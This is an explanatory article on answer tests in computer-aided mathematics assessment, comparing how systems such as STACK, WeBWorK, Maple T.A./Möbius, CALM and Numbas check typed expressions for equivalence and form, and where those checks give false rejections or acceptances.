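# Answer Tests in Computer-Aided Assessment of Mathematics

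## What an answer test is, and the systems that use them

Computer-aided assessment of mathematics uses software to set and mark mathematical exercises. When a student picks an option from a list, marking is a lookup. Marking is difficult when the student types an expression, because the same answer can be typed in many ways. An answer test is the procedure that marks a typed expression. It compares the submitted answer with a reference answer (the correct answer supplied by the question's author, also called the key), or checks some property of the submitted answer, and returns a result. Universities have run such tests since the 1980s, largely for first-year courses in calculus and algebra.

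Suppose the correct answer to a question is `x^2-1` and a student types `(x-1)(x+1)`. The two expressions are the same polynomial, but a program that compares them character by character will mark the student wrong.

In *Computer Assessment in Mathematics*, a doctoral thesis from Heriot-Watt University, Wild (1996) lists ways a correct answer can fail this kind of comparison. A student may add spaces or a leading plus sign, or give a decimal instead of a fraction. If the key is cos(2x), the student may type `cos(2*x)`, or apply a double-angle formula and type 1 − 2 sin²(x). No question author can list every variant in advance, since even simple expressions have infinitely many. Wild quotes O'Shea, an earlier writer on computer teaching, who thought that marking by computer presented no problem as long as the response had to match the given answer exactly, a condition that seldom holds for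 typed mathematics.

### Value and form

Better programs first turn the typed characters into a parse tree, which represents the expression's operations and operands. The tree for `x^2-1` has a subtraction at the top, with a power (x to the 2) and the number 1 under it. The tree for `(x-1)(x+1)` has a multiplication at the top, with a subtraction and an addition under it. Parsing removes stray spaces and surplus brackets, so they don't affect the comparison as they would if the program compared strings. The two trees still differ, though, so the program needs another way to check whether the expressions are equivalent. It can substitute numbers for x and compare the results, or it can pass both expressions to a computer algebra system, a program such as Maxima or Maple that manipulates mathematical expressions symbolically.

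Two expressions are algebraically equivalent if they have the same value for all permitted values of their variables. For example, x² − 1 and (x − 1)(x + 1) are equivalent, but they differ in algebraic form, which is how an expression is written. The first is expanded and the second is factored.

Whether form matters depends on the question. If the task is to differentiate x³/3 − x, both x² − 1 and (x − 1)(x + 1) deserve the mark. If the task is to factor x² − 1, a student can type the question back unchanged, and a test that checks only equivalence will give full credit. According to *Mathematical expression*, in the documentation for Newcastle University's assessment system Numbas, evaluating the student's answer and the correct answer cannot show whether the student has rearranged an expression as asked, so the question's author must add a check on form.

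In the opening example, string comparison marked a right answer wrong, which is a false rejection. The equivalence test on the factoring question marks a wrong answer right, which is a false acceptance. Students have much more reason to report false rejections than false acceptances, so complaints are a biased measure of how well a test works.

The usual remedy is to check value and form separately. *Blended Mastery Learning in Mathematics* (Pelkola, Rasila and Sangwin, 2017) describes a typical set-up, in which the teacher specifies beforehand that the answer must be equivalent to the correct one and must also be, say, factored. Several answers can satisfy both conditions, such as (x − 1)(x + 2) and (x + 2)(x − 1). In STACK, an open-source system that many universities run inside the Moodle course platform, question authors state such requirements as independent properties.

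### What goes in and what comes out

STACK has an unusually explicit description of what an answer test is as a piece of software. STACK's *Answer tests*, a page of its documentation, gives one informal signature for all of them:

```
[Errors, Result, FeedBack, Note] = AnswerTest(StudentAnswer, TeacherAnswer, [Opt], [Raw])
```

The first two inputs are the student's answer and the teacher's, both as expressions that the computer algebra system can read. `Opt` holds any setting the test needs, such as a variable or a number of significant figures. `Raw` is the string exactly as the student typed it, which is needed because Maxima, the computer algebra system that STACK uses, drops trailing zeros. It reads 3.10 as 3.1, so a question that asks for two decimal places cannot be marked from the expression alone.

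The `Errors` output should normally be empty. `Result` is true, false or fail, where fail means that the test itself broke down. Without fail, a test that broke down would have to return true or false, and if it returned false, a student with a right answer would lose the mark. `Result` also determines the next step in the response tree, STACK's branching sequence of answer tests that sets the mark and the feedback. `FeedBack` is text for the student, which can depend on what the student typed and which the author can switch off. `Note` is a short record for the teacher's statistics, and each successive test adds its own note to the string.

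The order of the two answers matters, even though equivalence is symmetrical, because the feedback has to be about the student's expression and not the teacher's. Authors can also run a test by hand in Maxima. The documentation's sample call, `ATAlgEquiv((x-1)*(x+1), x^2-1)`, is the case from the opening, and it comes out true.

The catalogue sorts STACK's tests into eight families:

- Equivalence tests establish whether two expressions amount to the same thing. `AlgEquiv` is the standard one, and variants handle systems of equations or answers that differ only in the names of their variables.
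- Syntactic form tests check how the student wrote the answer: factored, expanded, in partial fractions, in lowest terms and so on.
- Rules-based tests allow only the differences that the author permits, typically the order and grouping of terms. Under such a test 1 + x matches x + 1, but x + x does not match 2x.
- Numerical tests check closeness to a target number, or the number of decimal places or significant figures.
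- Scientific tests deal with quantities that carry units.
- Calculus tests are for differentiation and integration, where a typical slip is to leave out the constant of integration.
- String tests match literal text or a pattern of characters.
- Subject-specific tests cover such things as sets and logical expressions.

String comparison is therefore still useful for questions where the characters themselves are the answer. Question authors can also transform an answer before testing it, for example by converting it to lower case so that X and x count as the same variable. They have to be careful with numerical tests, because a transformation can remove trailing zeros that the test needs.

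### From CALM to Numbas

In the 1970s, physics students at the University of Illinois typed algebraic expressions into PLATO, a computer teaching system, and simple routines in its authoring language checked them. The development of present-day answer tests is easier to trace from 1985, when Heriot-Watt started its Computer Aided Learning in Mathematics (CALM) project. CALM offered first-year science and engineering students theory, worked examples and a test, and the students liked the test best. One question was about an open box made by cutting a square from each corner of a square metal plate with sides of 451 cm. Students typed the volume, its first and second derivatives, and the two cut sizes that maximise and minimise the volume, each on a single line in notation like that of the programming language FORTRAN.

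CALM's designers had few tools. Sangwin (2012) notes in *Computer Aided Assessment of Mathematics Using STACK* that they had to write even the code for evaluating an expression at a point from scratch. Wild, who worked on the project, describes string comparison as a naive approach and explains that CALM compared values instead.

The routine took the key, the student's answer and an interval. It evaluated both expressions at a number of random points in the interval and calculated the relative error at each point, |key − answer| / |key|. If the error was within a set tolerance, the two agreed at that point. For a constant key close to zero, where the relative error becomes very large, the routine used the plain difference. It also allowed a set number of failures. For example, if the key is x + 1 and a student answers (x² − 1)/(x − 1), the two agree everywhere except at x = 1, where the student's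 expression is undefined. The student should not lose the mark because the routine happened to choose that point.

A poorly chosen interval could let a wrong answer pass. In one of Wild's examples, the key is 1/(1 + x²), the interval runs from −0.1 to 0.1, and the tolerance is 1 per cent. If a student types the wrong answer 1, its relative error is exactly x², which never exceeds 0.01 on the interval, so CALM marks it right. Wild concedes that one can always find an interval on which a given wrong answer passes, but replies that a student would need to know the correct answer to work it out.

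With two variables, sampling only the author's interval for each could miss a mistake. If the key is ln|(1 − x)(1 − y)| and both variables run from 2 to 10, a student who forgets the absolute value still gets the same number at every point, because both factors are negative and their product is positive. The mistake shows only when one variable is negative. CALM therefore sampled four regions, using the author's interval and its mirror image for each variable.

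Wild saw a deeper limitation in numerical evaluation, which discards an answer's structure. The resulting numbers don't show whether the student factored or expanded the expression. He built expression trees so that software could work with an answer's structure as well as its value. CALM's designers had meanwhile used a rough substitute for judging form, which Sangwin quotes as "the shortest answer is the right one".

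WeBWorK was the next of the systems still in wide use. Michael Gage and Arnold Pizer developed it at the University of Rochester in 1995, after a physicist colleague encouraged Gage to try CAPA, a homework system from Michigan State University. Gage and Pizer report in *WeBWorK* that the system's first class, in the autumn of 1996, had 29 students. Problem authors write in a language built on Perl, a general-purpose programming language.

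Gage and Pizer's main example is a question about an antiderivative. (They print the function to be integrated as x² sin(x³), but the answers they list are for x² cos(x³).) WeBWorK accepts `(1/3)*sin(x^3) + 7` and `(cos(x))^2 + sin(x^3)/3 + (sin(x))^2`, in which the two squares add up to 1. It also accepts `.3333*sin(x^3)`, which is not strictly an antiderivative because .3333 is not exactly 1/3. An exact symbolic test would reject that answer, but WeBWorK, like CALM, compares numerical values within a tolerance.

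AiM, short for Alice Interactive Mathematics, used a commercial computer algebra system, Maple. Kolokolnikov, Klai and Van den Bergh describe the web version of 2000, which used Maple both to mark answers and to display formulas, in *Using Maple and the Web to Administer Mathematics Tests*. They chose Maple to handle questions with infinitely many right answers, such as "compute an indefinite integral" or "give a non-zero matrix whose square is the identity". To mark the integral, AiM differentiated the student's answer. It also reported syntax errors immediately and without penalty. This was an early instance of validation, the step before marking in which the system checks that it can read an answer and shows how it has read it. At the time, two universities in Belgium and two in England were using AiM.

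Sangwin, who designed STACK, writes that AiM in effect forced question authors to become programmers, because each question needed its own substantial piece of computer algebra code. He responded by giving STACK a catalogue of ready-made tests. He developed STACK's first version in 2004 at the University of Birmingham with Laura Naismith, building it on the free system Maxima.

Maple acquired a commercial assessment product, Maple T.A., at about the same time. LaRose (2018), in *WeBWorK*, traces it to eGrade, a testing platform that John Orr wrote at the University of Nebraska in about 1999 and that became the basis of Maple T.A. in 2003. The product was later renamed Möbius and moved to a new company, DigitalEd, which began as an initiative within Maple's maker, Maplesoft, and joined Valsoft Corporation in 2026. Numbas went back to comparing values at random points and added a separate check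 on form, which CALM lacked.

| System | Origin | Engine | How it decides that two answers are equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | Heriot-Watt, 1985 | Its own code | Values at random points |
| WeBWorK | Rochester, 1995 | Its own code, in Perl | Values at random points |
| AiM | On the web by 2000 | Maple | Symbolic computation |
| Maple T.A., now Möbius | From eGrade, 2003 | Maple | Symbolic computation |
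| STACK | Birmingham, 2004 | Maxima | Symbolic computation |
| Numbas | Newcastle | Its own code | Values at random points |

The table is slightly simplified, since most of these systems let an author write a custom check. LON-CAPA, the successor to CAPA, offers both sampling and computer algebra, and lets the author judge which is safer for a given question. Sampling can miss a difference that occurs only between the sampled points, and a computer algebra system can fail to recognise that two expressions are equal.

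### How widely they are used

Counts of users are patchy. LaRose reported in September 2018 that more than 1,300 institutions used WeBWorK. WeBWorK's own site gave the same figure as of June 2020, and so did *WeBWorK where greening out is good*, an April 2026 article in the Campus Times, a student newspaper at Rochester. The figure has not changed in more than seven years, so probably nobody has recounted it, and it is best treated as a rough estimate.

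STACK's page in the Moodle plugin directory (Moodle, *STACK*) keeps a running count of sites, which stands at 2,264. Pelkola and colleagues reported about 700 in 2017. The count doesn't measure how many students use STACK, and a single site can be very large. At the Open University in Britain, students on seven modules attempted over 880,000 questions in 2015–16, and about 15 per cent of the questions used were STACK questions, second only to multiple choice. The count also leaves out copies that run outside Moodle. Sangwin (2015), introducing a survey of STACK's users, notes that developers of freely downloadable software have no built-in way to track who uses it.

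DigitalEd says that institutions worldwide use Möbius but gives no number. In October 2025, one of the founders of Numbas asked its users' mailing list who was using the system and for what. *Numbas usage* (Foster, 2025) drew replies from two British colleges. One had used Numbas for about five years and the other for more than ten.

All of these are small compared with the publishers' homework systems. LaRose put Pearson's MyMathLab at over 11 million students a year in 2018. Keady, Fitz-Gerald and colleagues write in *Computer-aided assessment in mathematical sciences* that MyMathLab also uses a computer algebra system, Mathematica. They add that in 2006 the commercial systems had no public documentation for question authors, whereas anyone can read the code of STACK or WeBWorK. Most detailed knowledge of answer tests therefore comes from the smaller, open systems.

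Reinforcement learning is a way of training a language model by rewarding outputs that score well. When the task is mathematics, it needs the same kind of program to score the model's final answer, called a reward checker or verifier. A string comparison would withhold the reward for (x − 1)(x + 1) when the key is x² − 1, even though the two expressions are equivalent.

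## Testing equivalence by simplifying the difference to zero

Two expressions are equal when subtracting one from the other leaves zero. STACK's standard equivalence test, `AlgEquiv`, relies on this fact, and so does the default marking code in Möbius. STACK's *Equivalence*, the documentation page for the test, reduces the calculation to a few lines of pseudocode:

```
If
  simplify(ex1-ex2) = 0
then
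  true
else
  false.
```

Subtracting one expression from the other means the software only has to recognise whether the difference is zero. It doesn't have to rewrite both expressions in a standard form and compare them, which matters because standard forms can take far too long to compute. Recognising zero is still hard, because zero can be written in infinitely many ways.

### Subtract, simplify, factor

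`AlgEquiv` first compares the types of the student's answer and the key. If the key is a set and the student typed an ordinary expression, the test can't subtract them, so the student gets a message that the answer should be a set, with a reminder to use curly brackets. If both are ordinary expressions, the test subtracts one from the other and fully simplifies the difference, even if the question's author has switched simplification off elsewhere in the question.

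Suppose the key is x² − 1 and the student types (x − 1)(x + 1). The difference is x² − 1 − (x − 1)(x + 1). Maxima's routine simplification does arithmetic and collects like terms, but it doesn't multiply out brackets, so the result isn't yet 0. STACK then factors the difference, everything cancels, and the result is 0. If the student had typed (x − 1)², the difference would be 2x − 2, which factors as 2(x − 1). This equals 0 when x is 1, but it isn't zero as an expression, so the test returns false.

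STACK checks the factors one at a time, because a product is zero if any of its factors is zero. For example, in the difference x(√(11 + 6√2) − 3 − √2), the bracket contains only numbers and equals zero, since (3 + √2)² = 11 + 6√2. Once STACK has established that, it can ignore the x.

Multiplying everything out, though the more obvious method, can produce enormous expressions. `AlgEquiv` correctly accepts (a − x)^6000 for (x − a)^6000; the two are equal because 6000 is even. Each has 6,001 terms when expanded, with coefficients of up to about 1,800 digits.

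Factoring can also cause problems. STACK's documentation warns about x^105 − 1, which has two terms but factors into eight polynomials, one of them of degree 48, and about e^(10k) − e^(10x), a difference of two tenth powers. The test also expands trigonometric functions of sums and multiples into functions of single angles. It needs this to verify that cos(x + y) equals cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but the same expansion turns sin(100k) into fifty terms in sin k and cos k.

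When an expression grows like this, the calculation can run into the time limit. Authors have two switches for such questions:

```
algebraic_equivalence_factorp:false;
algebraic_equivalence_trigexpandp:false;
```

The first switch turns off factoring and the second turns off trigonometric expansion. STACK's developers acknowledge that both reduce the strength of the test. With factoring off, the test will probably fail to recognise the equivalence of pairs such as the cube roots of (x + 3)²(x + 3) and (x + 3)(x² + 6x + 9), which the developers list under the heading "Need to factor internally". With trigonometric expansion off, it may also miss identities like the one for cos(x + y). An author who uses the switches accepts some more false rejections so that the test can finish.

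### Which pairs the test rejects, and why

STACK's developers keep a large set of trial pairs and publish the test's result for each. The results here come from a May 2024 copy of STACK's *AlgEquiv* on a server at Université Grenoble Alpes. STACK's *Development History* shows that a release in June 2026 added support for newer versions of Maxima. A new version can change which expressions simplify, so a few of the results may have changed since. The documentation for the current release still describes the failures with decimals, sets and cube roots.

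| Student's answer | Key | Why `AlgEquiv` rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| `x` | `sqrt(x^2)` | The two differ when x is negative |
| `sqrt((x-3)*(x-5))` | `sqrt(x-3)*sqrt(x-5)` | The two differ when x is below 3 |
| `(a^b)^c` | `a^(b*c)` | They are equal only under an assumption, such as a > 0 |
| `(-1)^n*cos(x)^n` | `(-cos(x))^n` | They are equal if n is a whole number, but Maxima has no such information |
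| `452` | `4.52*10^2` | Floating-point rounding |
| `100.4-80.0` | `20.4` | Floating-point rounding |
| `(sqrt(108)+10)^(1/3)-(sqrt(108)-10)^(1/3)` | `2` | Maxima does not reduce the difference to zero |
| `cot(%pi/20)+cot(%pi/24)-cot(%pi/10)` | `sqrt(1)+sqrt(2)+sqrt(3)+sqrt(4)+sqrt(5)+sqrt(6)` | Maxima does not reduce the difference to zero |
| `abs(x^2-4)` | `abs(x-2)*abs(x+2)` | Maxima does not reduce the difference to zero |

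The square root of x² is x only when x is positive or zero. When x is −3, it is 3. `AlgEquiv` therefore correctly accepts |x| for √(x²) and rejects x, though this can surprise teachers. In *equivalence examination in STACK*, a thread on the Moodle forum, Rudd had √5·a as the key and asked whether she needed to enter √(5a²) as a second right answer. Tim Hunt, a Moodle developer, asked in reply what happens when a is −1, where the first expression gives −√5 and the second gives √5. Sangwin confirmed that the developers had chosen this behaviour.

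Some pairs of expressions are equivalent only under an assumption. For example, the school algebra rule that (a^b)^c equals a^(bc) can fail when a is negative. With a = −1, b = 2 and c = ½, the left side is √1 = 1 and the right side is (−1)¹ = −1. STACK's *Simplification & ordering* calls rejecting this pair a design decision, not a bug, but admits that it might surprise someone teaching the rules of indices for the first time. The question author can make the pair pass by adding `assume(a>0)` to the code that runs before the test.

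This problem is common in applied mathematics, where letters stand for lengths, masses and times. A student can correctly move a length L inside a square root as L², but Maxima treats √(L²) as |L| because it has no information that L is positive. Although this assumption is obvious to the student and the teacher, it has to be coded into the question.

`AlgEquiv` is inconsistent about requiring assumptions. It accepts log(a²b) when the key is 2 log a + log b, with no assumption declared, although this identity also requires a to be positive. If a is −1 and b is 1, log(a²b) is 0, while log a has no real value.

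Maxima stores decimals as binary fractions, and most decimals have no exact binary form. The rounding can leave a tiny nonzero difference between equivalent answers. For example, multiplying 4.52 by 10² gives a number just short of 452, so the test returns false. The test accepts 0.5 for 1/2 and 0.051 for 51/1000, presumably because Maxima turns the fraction into the same stored number. It rejects 0.333333333333333 for 1/3, whereas WeBWorK, which allows a tolerance, accepts .3333 as a coefficient.

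In an example from STACK's *Numerical rounding*, the question author calculates the key as 1 − (0.29 + 0.18 + 0.35), which Maxima displays as 0.18. If a student types 0.18, the test returns false because the two stored numbers differ slightly. The page tells authors to use STACK's numerical tests for decimals, or to calculate in exact fractions and convert to a decimal at the end.

**True identities that Maxima does not prove.** The cube-root expression in the table comes from Gerolamo Cardano's algebra book *Ars Magna* and is easy to simplify by hand. Since √108 = 6√3 and (√3 + 1)³ = 6√3 + 10, the first cube root is √3 + 1. Similarly, the second is √3 − 1, so their difference is 2. Maxima's routines, at least as STACK applies them, don't simplify the expression to 2, so `AlgEquiv` rejects the answer.

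The cotangent sum is also true, with both sides about 10.83. The author can make the pair pass by running the student's answer through `trigeval`, a Maxima function that replaces trigonometric values with roots.

Some failures are less unusual than these two and occur in ordinary coursework. `AlgEquiv` rejects asinh(x) when the expected answer is ln(x + √(x² + 1)), although these are the two standard ways of writing an integral of 1/√(x² + 1). It rejects arctan(1/2) for π/2 − arctan 2. It also rejects ln|x² − 9| for ln|x − 3| + ln|x + 3|, where a student has combined two logarithms after integrating by partial fractions.

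STACK's developers use a negative number to mark 23 rows of the table as known failures. The logarithm pair is instead listed as an ordinary rejection, as if the two expressions were different, so the flagged rows undercount the false rejections. One row is also flagged by mistake. It pairs a(1 + √2) = b with a = b(√2 − 1)/3, but 1/(1 + √2) is √2 − 1, so the division by 3 is an error and the test correctly rejects the pair.

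No improvement to Maxima could remove every failure of this kind. According to its manual, giving all equivalent expressions one common form is impossible in theory because the system can express so much. Better routines can reduce the number of failures, and the developers have made such improvements. In December 2020, for example, STACK began loading an extra Maxima trigonometry package automatically.

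### Why a pair can pass on its own and fail inside a set

As expressions, (x − a)^6000 and (a − x)^6000 pass. Put each of them in curly brackets, and `AlgEquiv` returns false.

Software can't subtract one set from another and look for zero. Sets have no order, so STACK would first have to match the elements of one set with those of the other. It also has to remove duplicates. Instead of subtracting, Maxima tries to write every element in a standard form, and STACK compares the resulting strings. STACK therefore never computes the difference (x − a)^6000 − (a − x)^6000, and the strings for the two terms don't match.

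This matters most for equations with more than one solution, where a set is the natural answer. Suppose the question asks for the solutions of 3x² + 3x − 4 = 0. A student who uses the quadratic formula might type (−3 + √(9 + 48))/6 for one solution, while a student who completes the square might type −1/2 + √(1/4 + 4/3) for the same solution. `AlgEquiv` accepts these as equal when it compares them as single numbers, because it applies `radcan`, a Maxima function that simplifies roots, to any numbers in the difference. It doesn't apply `radcan` inside a set, so one of these students may lose the mark.

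The author can fix this by applying `radcan` to both sets before comparing them. In STACK's results, {−√2/√3} and {−2/√6} fail the test as written but pass after `radcan` is applied. Another pair of sets also needs a second simplifying function, with a special option switched on.

STACK's developers decided against building these functions into the test, which would have saved authors from having to think about them. `radcan` expands some expressions, which in a set would bring back the growth that the test avoids by factoring. `trigrat`, which simplifies trigonometric expressions, has the same drawback because it rewrites powers of cosines in terms of multiple angles. According to STACK's page, it can probably handle cos(n)^20 but not cos(n)^2000. The page's most extreme example is (x + y) raised to the power 2^100, which no computer will ever finish expanding.

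Someone who has set a quadratic equation can predict that the answers will contain square roots and no high powers, and so can apply `radcan` safely. The general test has to handle answers to any question, so it can't rely on such predictions. The developers' conclusion that no single rule works for every case is persuasive, but it leaves a lot to the question's author, and a teacher who has never heard of `radcan` will probably learn about it when a student complains.

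### Maple T.A. and Möbius: the author writes the test

In STACK, the author picks a ready-made test from the catalogue. In Maple T.A. and Möbius, an author who wants Maple to mark an answer uses a Maple-graded question, which contains a short program. DigitalEd's *Author a Maple-graded question* describes how this program refers to the student's answer as `$RESPONSE` and to the key as `$ANSWER`. Möbius replaces `$RESPONSE` with the student's answer and sends the code to Maple. The last line must produce true, false, or a number between 0 and 1 for partial credit.

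If the author changes nothing, the code is one line:

```
evalb(($ANSWER)-($RESPONSE)=0);
```

This looks like STACK's pseudocode, but the simplifying step is missing. Maple's `evalb` reports whether a statement is true as it stands, after only the most basic automatic tidying. Suppose the key is 1/x − 1/(x + 1), and a student combines the fractions and types 1/(x(x + 1)). Three versions of the code behave as follows:

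| Code | Result |
|---|---|
| `evalb((1/x-1/(x+1))-1/(x*(x+1))=0)` | false |
| `evalb(normal((1/x-1/(x+1))-1/(x*(x+1)))=0)` | true |
| `evalb(simplify((1/x-1/(x+1))-1/(x*(x+1)))=0)` | true |

In the first row, `evalb` compares three separate fractions with 0, and they don't match. The function `normal` puts the fractions over a common denominator, which gives the numerator (x + 1) − x − 1, or 0. `normal` is fast and dependable for fractions built from polynomials, but it doesn't use trigonometric identities, so it wouldn't reduce sin²x + cos²x − 1 to 0. `simplify` handles trigonometry and much else, but its behaviour is harder to predict.

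DigitalEd's guidance on the default is confusing. The page says that Maple-graded questions automatically accept all equivalent responses unless the author's code provides otherwise, but just below that it describes the default line as a basic check. The second description is accurate. An author who relies on the first will wrongly reject answers from students who combine fractions or leave an answer factored.

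DigitalEd's *View example Maple grading code* offers stronger lines to copy. One replaces `evalb` with `is`, a Maple function that tries to prove the statement. Another, for symbolic expressions, is

```
evalb(simplify(($ANSWER)-($RESPONSE),symbolic)=0);
```

The option `symbolic` lets Maple ignore questions of sign, so that √(x²) simplifies to x and the author doesn't have to declare that a length is positive. This code therefore also accepts x when the key is √(x²), an answer that STACK deliberately rejects. The option is probably a good choice for a physics question, but it would produce false acceptances in a question on absolute values, and the line of code contains no warning of this.

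The University of Waterloo in Canada has published its staff's working notes on problems that arose when students answered Maple-graded questions. A 2019 page of these notes, *Maple Grading Issues*, deals with negative exponents. The usual marking code worked for most expressions but not for certain simple derivatives. The remedy was to apply `normal` to the key, apply `simplify` to both the key and the student's answer, and then compare the results. This was necessary even when the problem involved only a constant times a power of x, with exponents from 1 to 6. The code was also more reliable when the answer was defined inside the grading code than in the part of the question that generates its random values, though the page does not explain why. The index page, *Maple Issues*, warns that even answers as simple as 1/x can be surprisingly difficult to grade.

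Other notes concern how Maple reads an answer, before it does any algebra. Staff at the University of Waterloo reported in 2022 that they now had to use Maple's own syntax or symbolic entry for Maple-graded questions. They listed the consequences:

- In `e^x`, Maple reads e as an unknown constant. The key is exp(x), so the difference is exp(x) − e^x with an unrelated letter e, and no amount of simplification will make it zero. Möbius's ordinary formula questions do recognise e^x.
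- `xy` is a single variable with a two-letter name, and not x times y. For a key of 2xy, the staff's workaround was to write the key as `2*xy`, so that it contains the same misreading.
- When one bracket directly follows another, Maple can take the first as the name of a function and the second as its input.
- If a student puts a one-character exponent of e in brackets, as in e^(2), Maple reads it as a derivative, here the second derivative of e.
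- Products such as nπ and π(x − 1) need repair too. The staff's code searches the student's answer as text, inserts the missing multiplication sign, and turns the result back into an expression.

Students can avoid most of this by typing every multiplication sign, and the instructions tell them to. Maple T.A.'s *Basic Math Syntax in the System*, a help page for students, requires the asterisk in questions that use Maple syntax, although other questions accept `2x` or `x y` with a space. The University of Waterloo's *Maple T.A. Quick Reference* tells students to type e as `exp(1)`. But the rules vary between questions, and DigitalEd's guide notes that students can't tell which kind they are answering unless the question's author explains it. The Waterloo staff concluded that one cannot expect students to type the multiplication sign consistently.

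The answer key can also be wrong. In 2023, another page of the University of Waterloo's *Maple Grading Issues* described a case in which Möbius received −√3, calculated in Maple, as "NaN", the code for an undefined number, but received −6√3 correctly.

Because Möbius inserts the student's answer into a program, a student can also submit a command. If the question asks for the value of sin(π/4), the student can type `sin(Pi/4)`, and Maple will work it out. DigitalEd tells question authors to write code that prevents this. For a question that asks students to factor x² − 1, where a student could type `factor(x^2-1)`, it supplies a line that blocks only that command, by marking any answer that contains the word "factor" wrong. `AlgEquiv` has the same weakness when used alone. It accepts `diff(x^2,x)`, the command to differentiate x², as equal to 2x, so STACK needs a separate list of forbidden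 words to block such commands.

### Not shown equal, recorded as wrong

When a test that subtracts and simplifies makes an error, it is usually to reject a correct answer. If each step of the simplification is valid and the result is zero, the two expressions are equal, so accepting the answer is right. If the result isn't zero, the answer may be wrong, or the software may have missed a simplification. All of STACK's flagged rows are false rejections, except the one with the mistaken division by 3. The rows include only cases that developers thought of or heard about, so they can't be used to estimate how often students encounter such errors.

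False acceptances occur mainly when Maxima takes a step that is valid under its own rules but wrong for the question. For example, `AlgEquiv` accepts dy/dx for d²y/dx² because Maxima treats y as a constant unless the author has written it as a function of x, so both derivatives are zero. The STACK variant `AlgEquivNouns` leaves derivatives unevaluated if the author enters them in a special form. `AlgEquiv` also accepts a > 1 for x > 1, because it compares inequalities by the set of numbers they describe and ignores the variable's name.

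The marks don't show when a correct answer has been wrongly rejected. STACK gives a fail result only when the test breaks down, for example because the student's answer contains a division by zero or because part of Maxima is missing from the server, as happened to Garces Vernier (*algebraic_equivalence*, a Moodle forum thread). With Cardano's expression, the test runs to the end without reaching zero and returns false. It also returns false for cos x cos y + sin x sin y when the key is cos(x + y), which is a sign error. In both cases the note for the teacher's statistics is blank, so a teacher who reads the records can't tell the right answer from the wrong one.

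A failed test can also produce misleading feedback. The expected answer to one of STACK's trial questions is a list of sines beginning with √(2 − √2)/2. The trial answer begins with sin(π/8), which is the same number, but the feedback underlines it in red and labels it incorrect.

Maple's `is` returns FAIL instead of false when it can't settle a comparison. But a Möbius question has to end in true, false or a number, so the question's author must decide how to grade a FAIL.

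For Cardano's expression, the STACK documentation recommends adding a numerical test when the answer is known to be a number. The question author can put this test on the branch that follows a false result. It calculates both sides as decimals and accepts the answer if they agree closely enough.

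## Testing equivalence by evaluating at random points

A numerical check quickly settles whether Cardano's expression equals 2, because its decimal value agrees with 2 to every digit a computer can calculate. WeBWorK marks formulas this way by default. Like CALM in 1985, it compares the values of the student's answer and the key at a few points, without trying to prove that the two are equal. This method avoids most of the failures of symbolic simplification but has its own, nearly all of which depend on which points the software picks.

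### WeBWorK's procedure

The default settings appear in WeBWorK's *MathObjects-based Answer Checkers*:

```
tolerance    => .0001,
tolType      => 'relative',
zeroLevel    => 1E-14,
zeroLevelTol => 1E-12,
limits       => [-2,2],
num_points   => 5,
```

With these settings, marking a formula takes four steps:

1. WeBWorK draws a random value between −2 and 2 for each variable and evaluates the key. According to WeBWorK's *Formula (MathObject Class)*, if the key has no value at that point, the software discards the point and draws another. It needs five usable points.
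2. It evaluates the student's answer at the same five points. If the student's answer has no value at one of them, the answer is wrong, and the student gets a message that it has a different domain from the correct answer.
3. At each point the two numbers may differ by at most 0.0001 of the key's value, or 0.01 per cent.
4. If one of the numbers is smaller than 10⁻¹⁴, the software treats it as zero, and the other number matches if it is smaller than 10⁻¹². Without this rule, a key of exactly 0 would never match an answer that rounding had turned into 10⁻¹⁶.

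The default tolerance varies more than the listing suggests. Jordan, in *Is default tolerance set correctly in pg/lib/Value.pm?*, found that it was 0.0001 in problems that don't declare a context (the set of rules for reading and comparing answers) and 0.001 in problems that declare the ordinary numeric context. Davide Cervone, a WeBWorK developer, proposed a fix. He explained that the software sets up its default context before the course's settings are available, so problems that rely on the default never receive them.

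The answer `.3333` for 1/3 has a relative error of exactly 0.0001, so it passes at the looser setting and is right at the limit of the stricter one. In the University of Oregon guide *How to Create WeBWorK Problems*, Dugger gives the default as 0.001 but has seen cases where it didn't seem to work as advertised, probably because of the same discrepancy. His first example declares no context, and the range he reports for a key of 5/2, from 2.49975 to 2.50025, corresponds to a tolerance of 0.0001.

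Dugger advises authors never to rely on the default tolerance. An absolute tolerance of 0.001 is useless if the answer is 0.000032, and a relative tolerance of 0.01 accepts 122,279 when the answer is 123,512. He concludes that no single setting works for every problem, and he avoids relative tolerance altogether because students can't tell why one answer passes and another fails.

Authors can change any of these settings for a whole problem, and can also set the interval for a single variable or formula. They can specify test points to replace the random ones (`test_points`) or add to them (`test_at`). Another option allows answers to differ from the key by a constant, which is useful for antiderivatives.

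Because of the rule in step 1, swapping the key and the student's answer can change the result. If the key is ln|x| and a student types ln x, the student's answer has no value when x is negative, so it passes only if all five points are positive, which has a probability of 1 in 32. WeBWorK's documentation recommends fixing the points at −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, so that ln x always fails. If instead the key is ln x and the student types ln|x|, WeBWorK discards every negative point, because the key has no value there, and the student passes every time. To catch this difference, the author has to switch on `checkUndefinedPoints`, which keeps such points and requires the student's answer to be undefined at them too.

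### Why a few points are usually enough

If the key and the answer are both polynomials in x, so is their difference, and unless it is zero everywhere, it can equal zero at no more values of x than its degree. Five distinct points are therefore enough to establish equivalence with certainty when the difference has degree 4 or less. For higher degrees, the chance of error is tiny. WeBWorK's *How to list Context flags* shows a granularity of 1000, which divides the interval into steps of 0.004 and so gives 1,001 possible values. If the difference has degree 10, it is zero at no more than 10 of those values, and the chance that five independent draws all pick one of them is about one in ten billion. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a standard result in computer science, gives a similar bound for several variables. But this reasoning requires exact arithmetic. With a tolerance, the difference only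 has to be small at the five points, and a polynomial can be small over a whole interval. If the key is x² + 1, the wrong answer 1.00005(x² + 1) passes at every point that the software could draw.

### How other systems choose their points

Four other systems that can mark by sampling make different choices, as does mitxgraders, a library of grading tools for courses on the edX platform, described in its *FormulaGrader* documentation. WebAssign, a commercial homework system, uses the same three points for every student. WIMS, an open-source server for online exercises, averages the differences instead of judging each point separately.

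| System | Points | Where they fall | What counts as agreement | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeBWorK | 5, random | −2 to 2 | Within 0.01% of the key, or 0.1% in many courses | None |
| Numbas | Number set by the author | Random in the author's range, or from a generator | Absolute or relative difference, or equality after rounding | Limit set by the author |
| LON-CAPA | None unless the author specifies some | Fixed points, random points or both | Within the author's tolerance | None |
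| mitxgraders | 5, random | 1 to 5 | Within 0.01% of the key | None unless the author allows some |
| WebAssign | 3, fixed | About 0.123, 0.346 and 0.890 | Within 0.001 | None |
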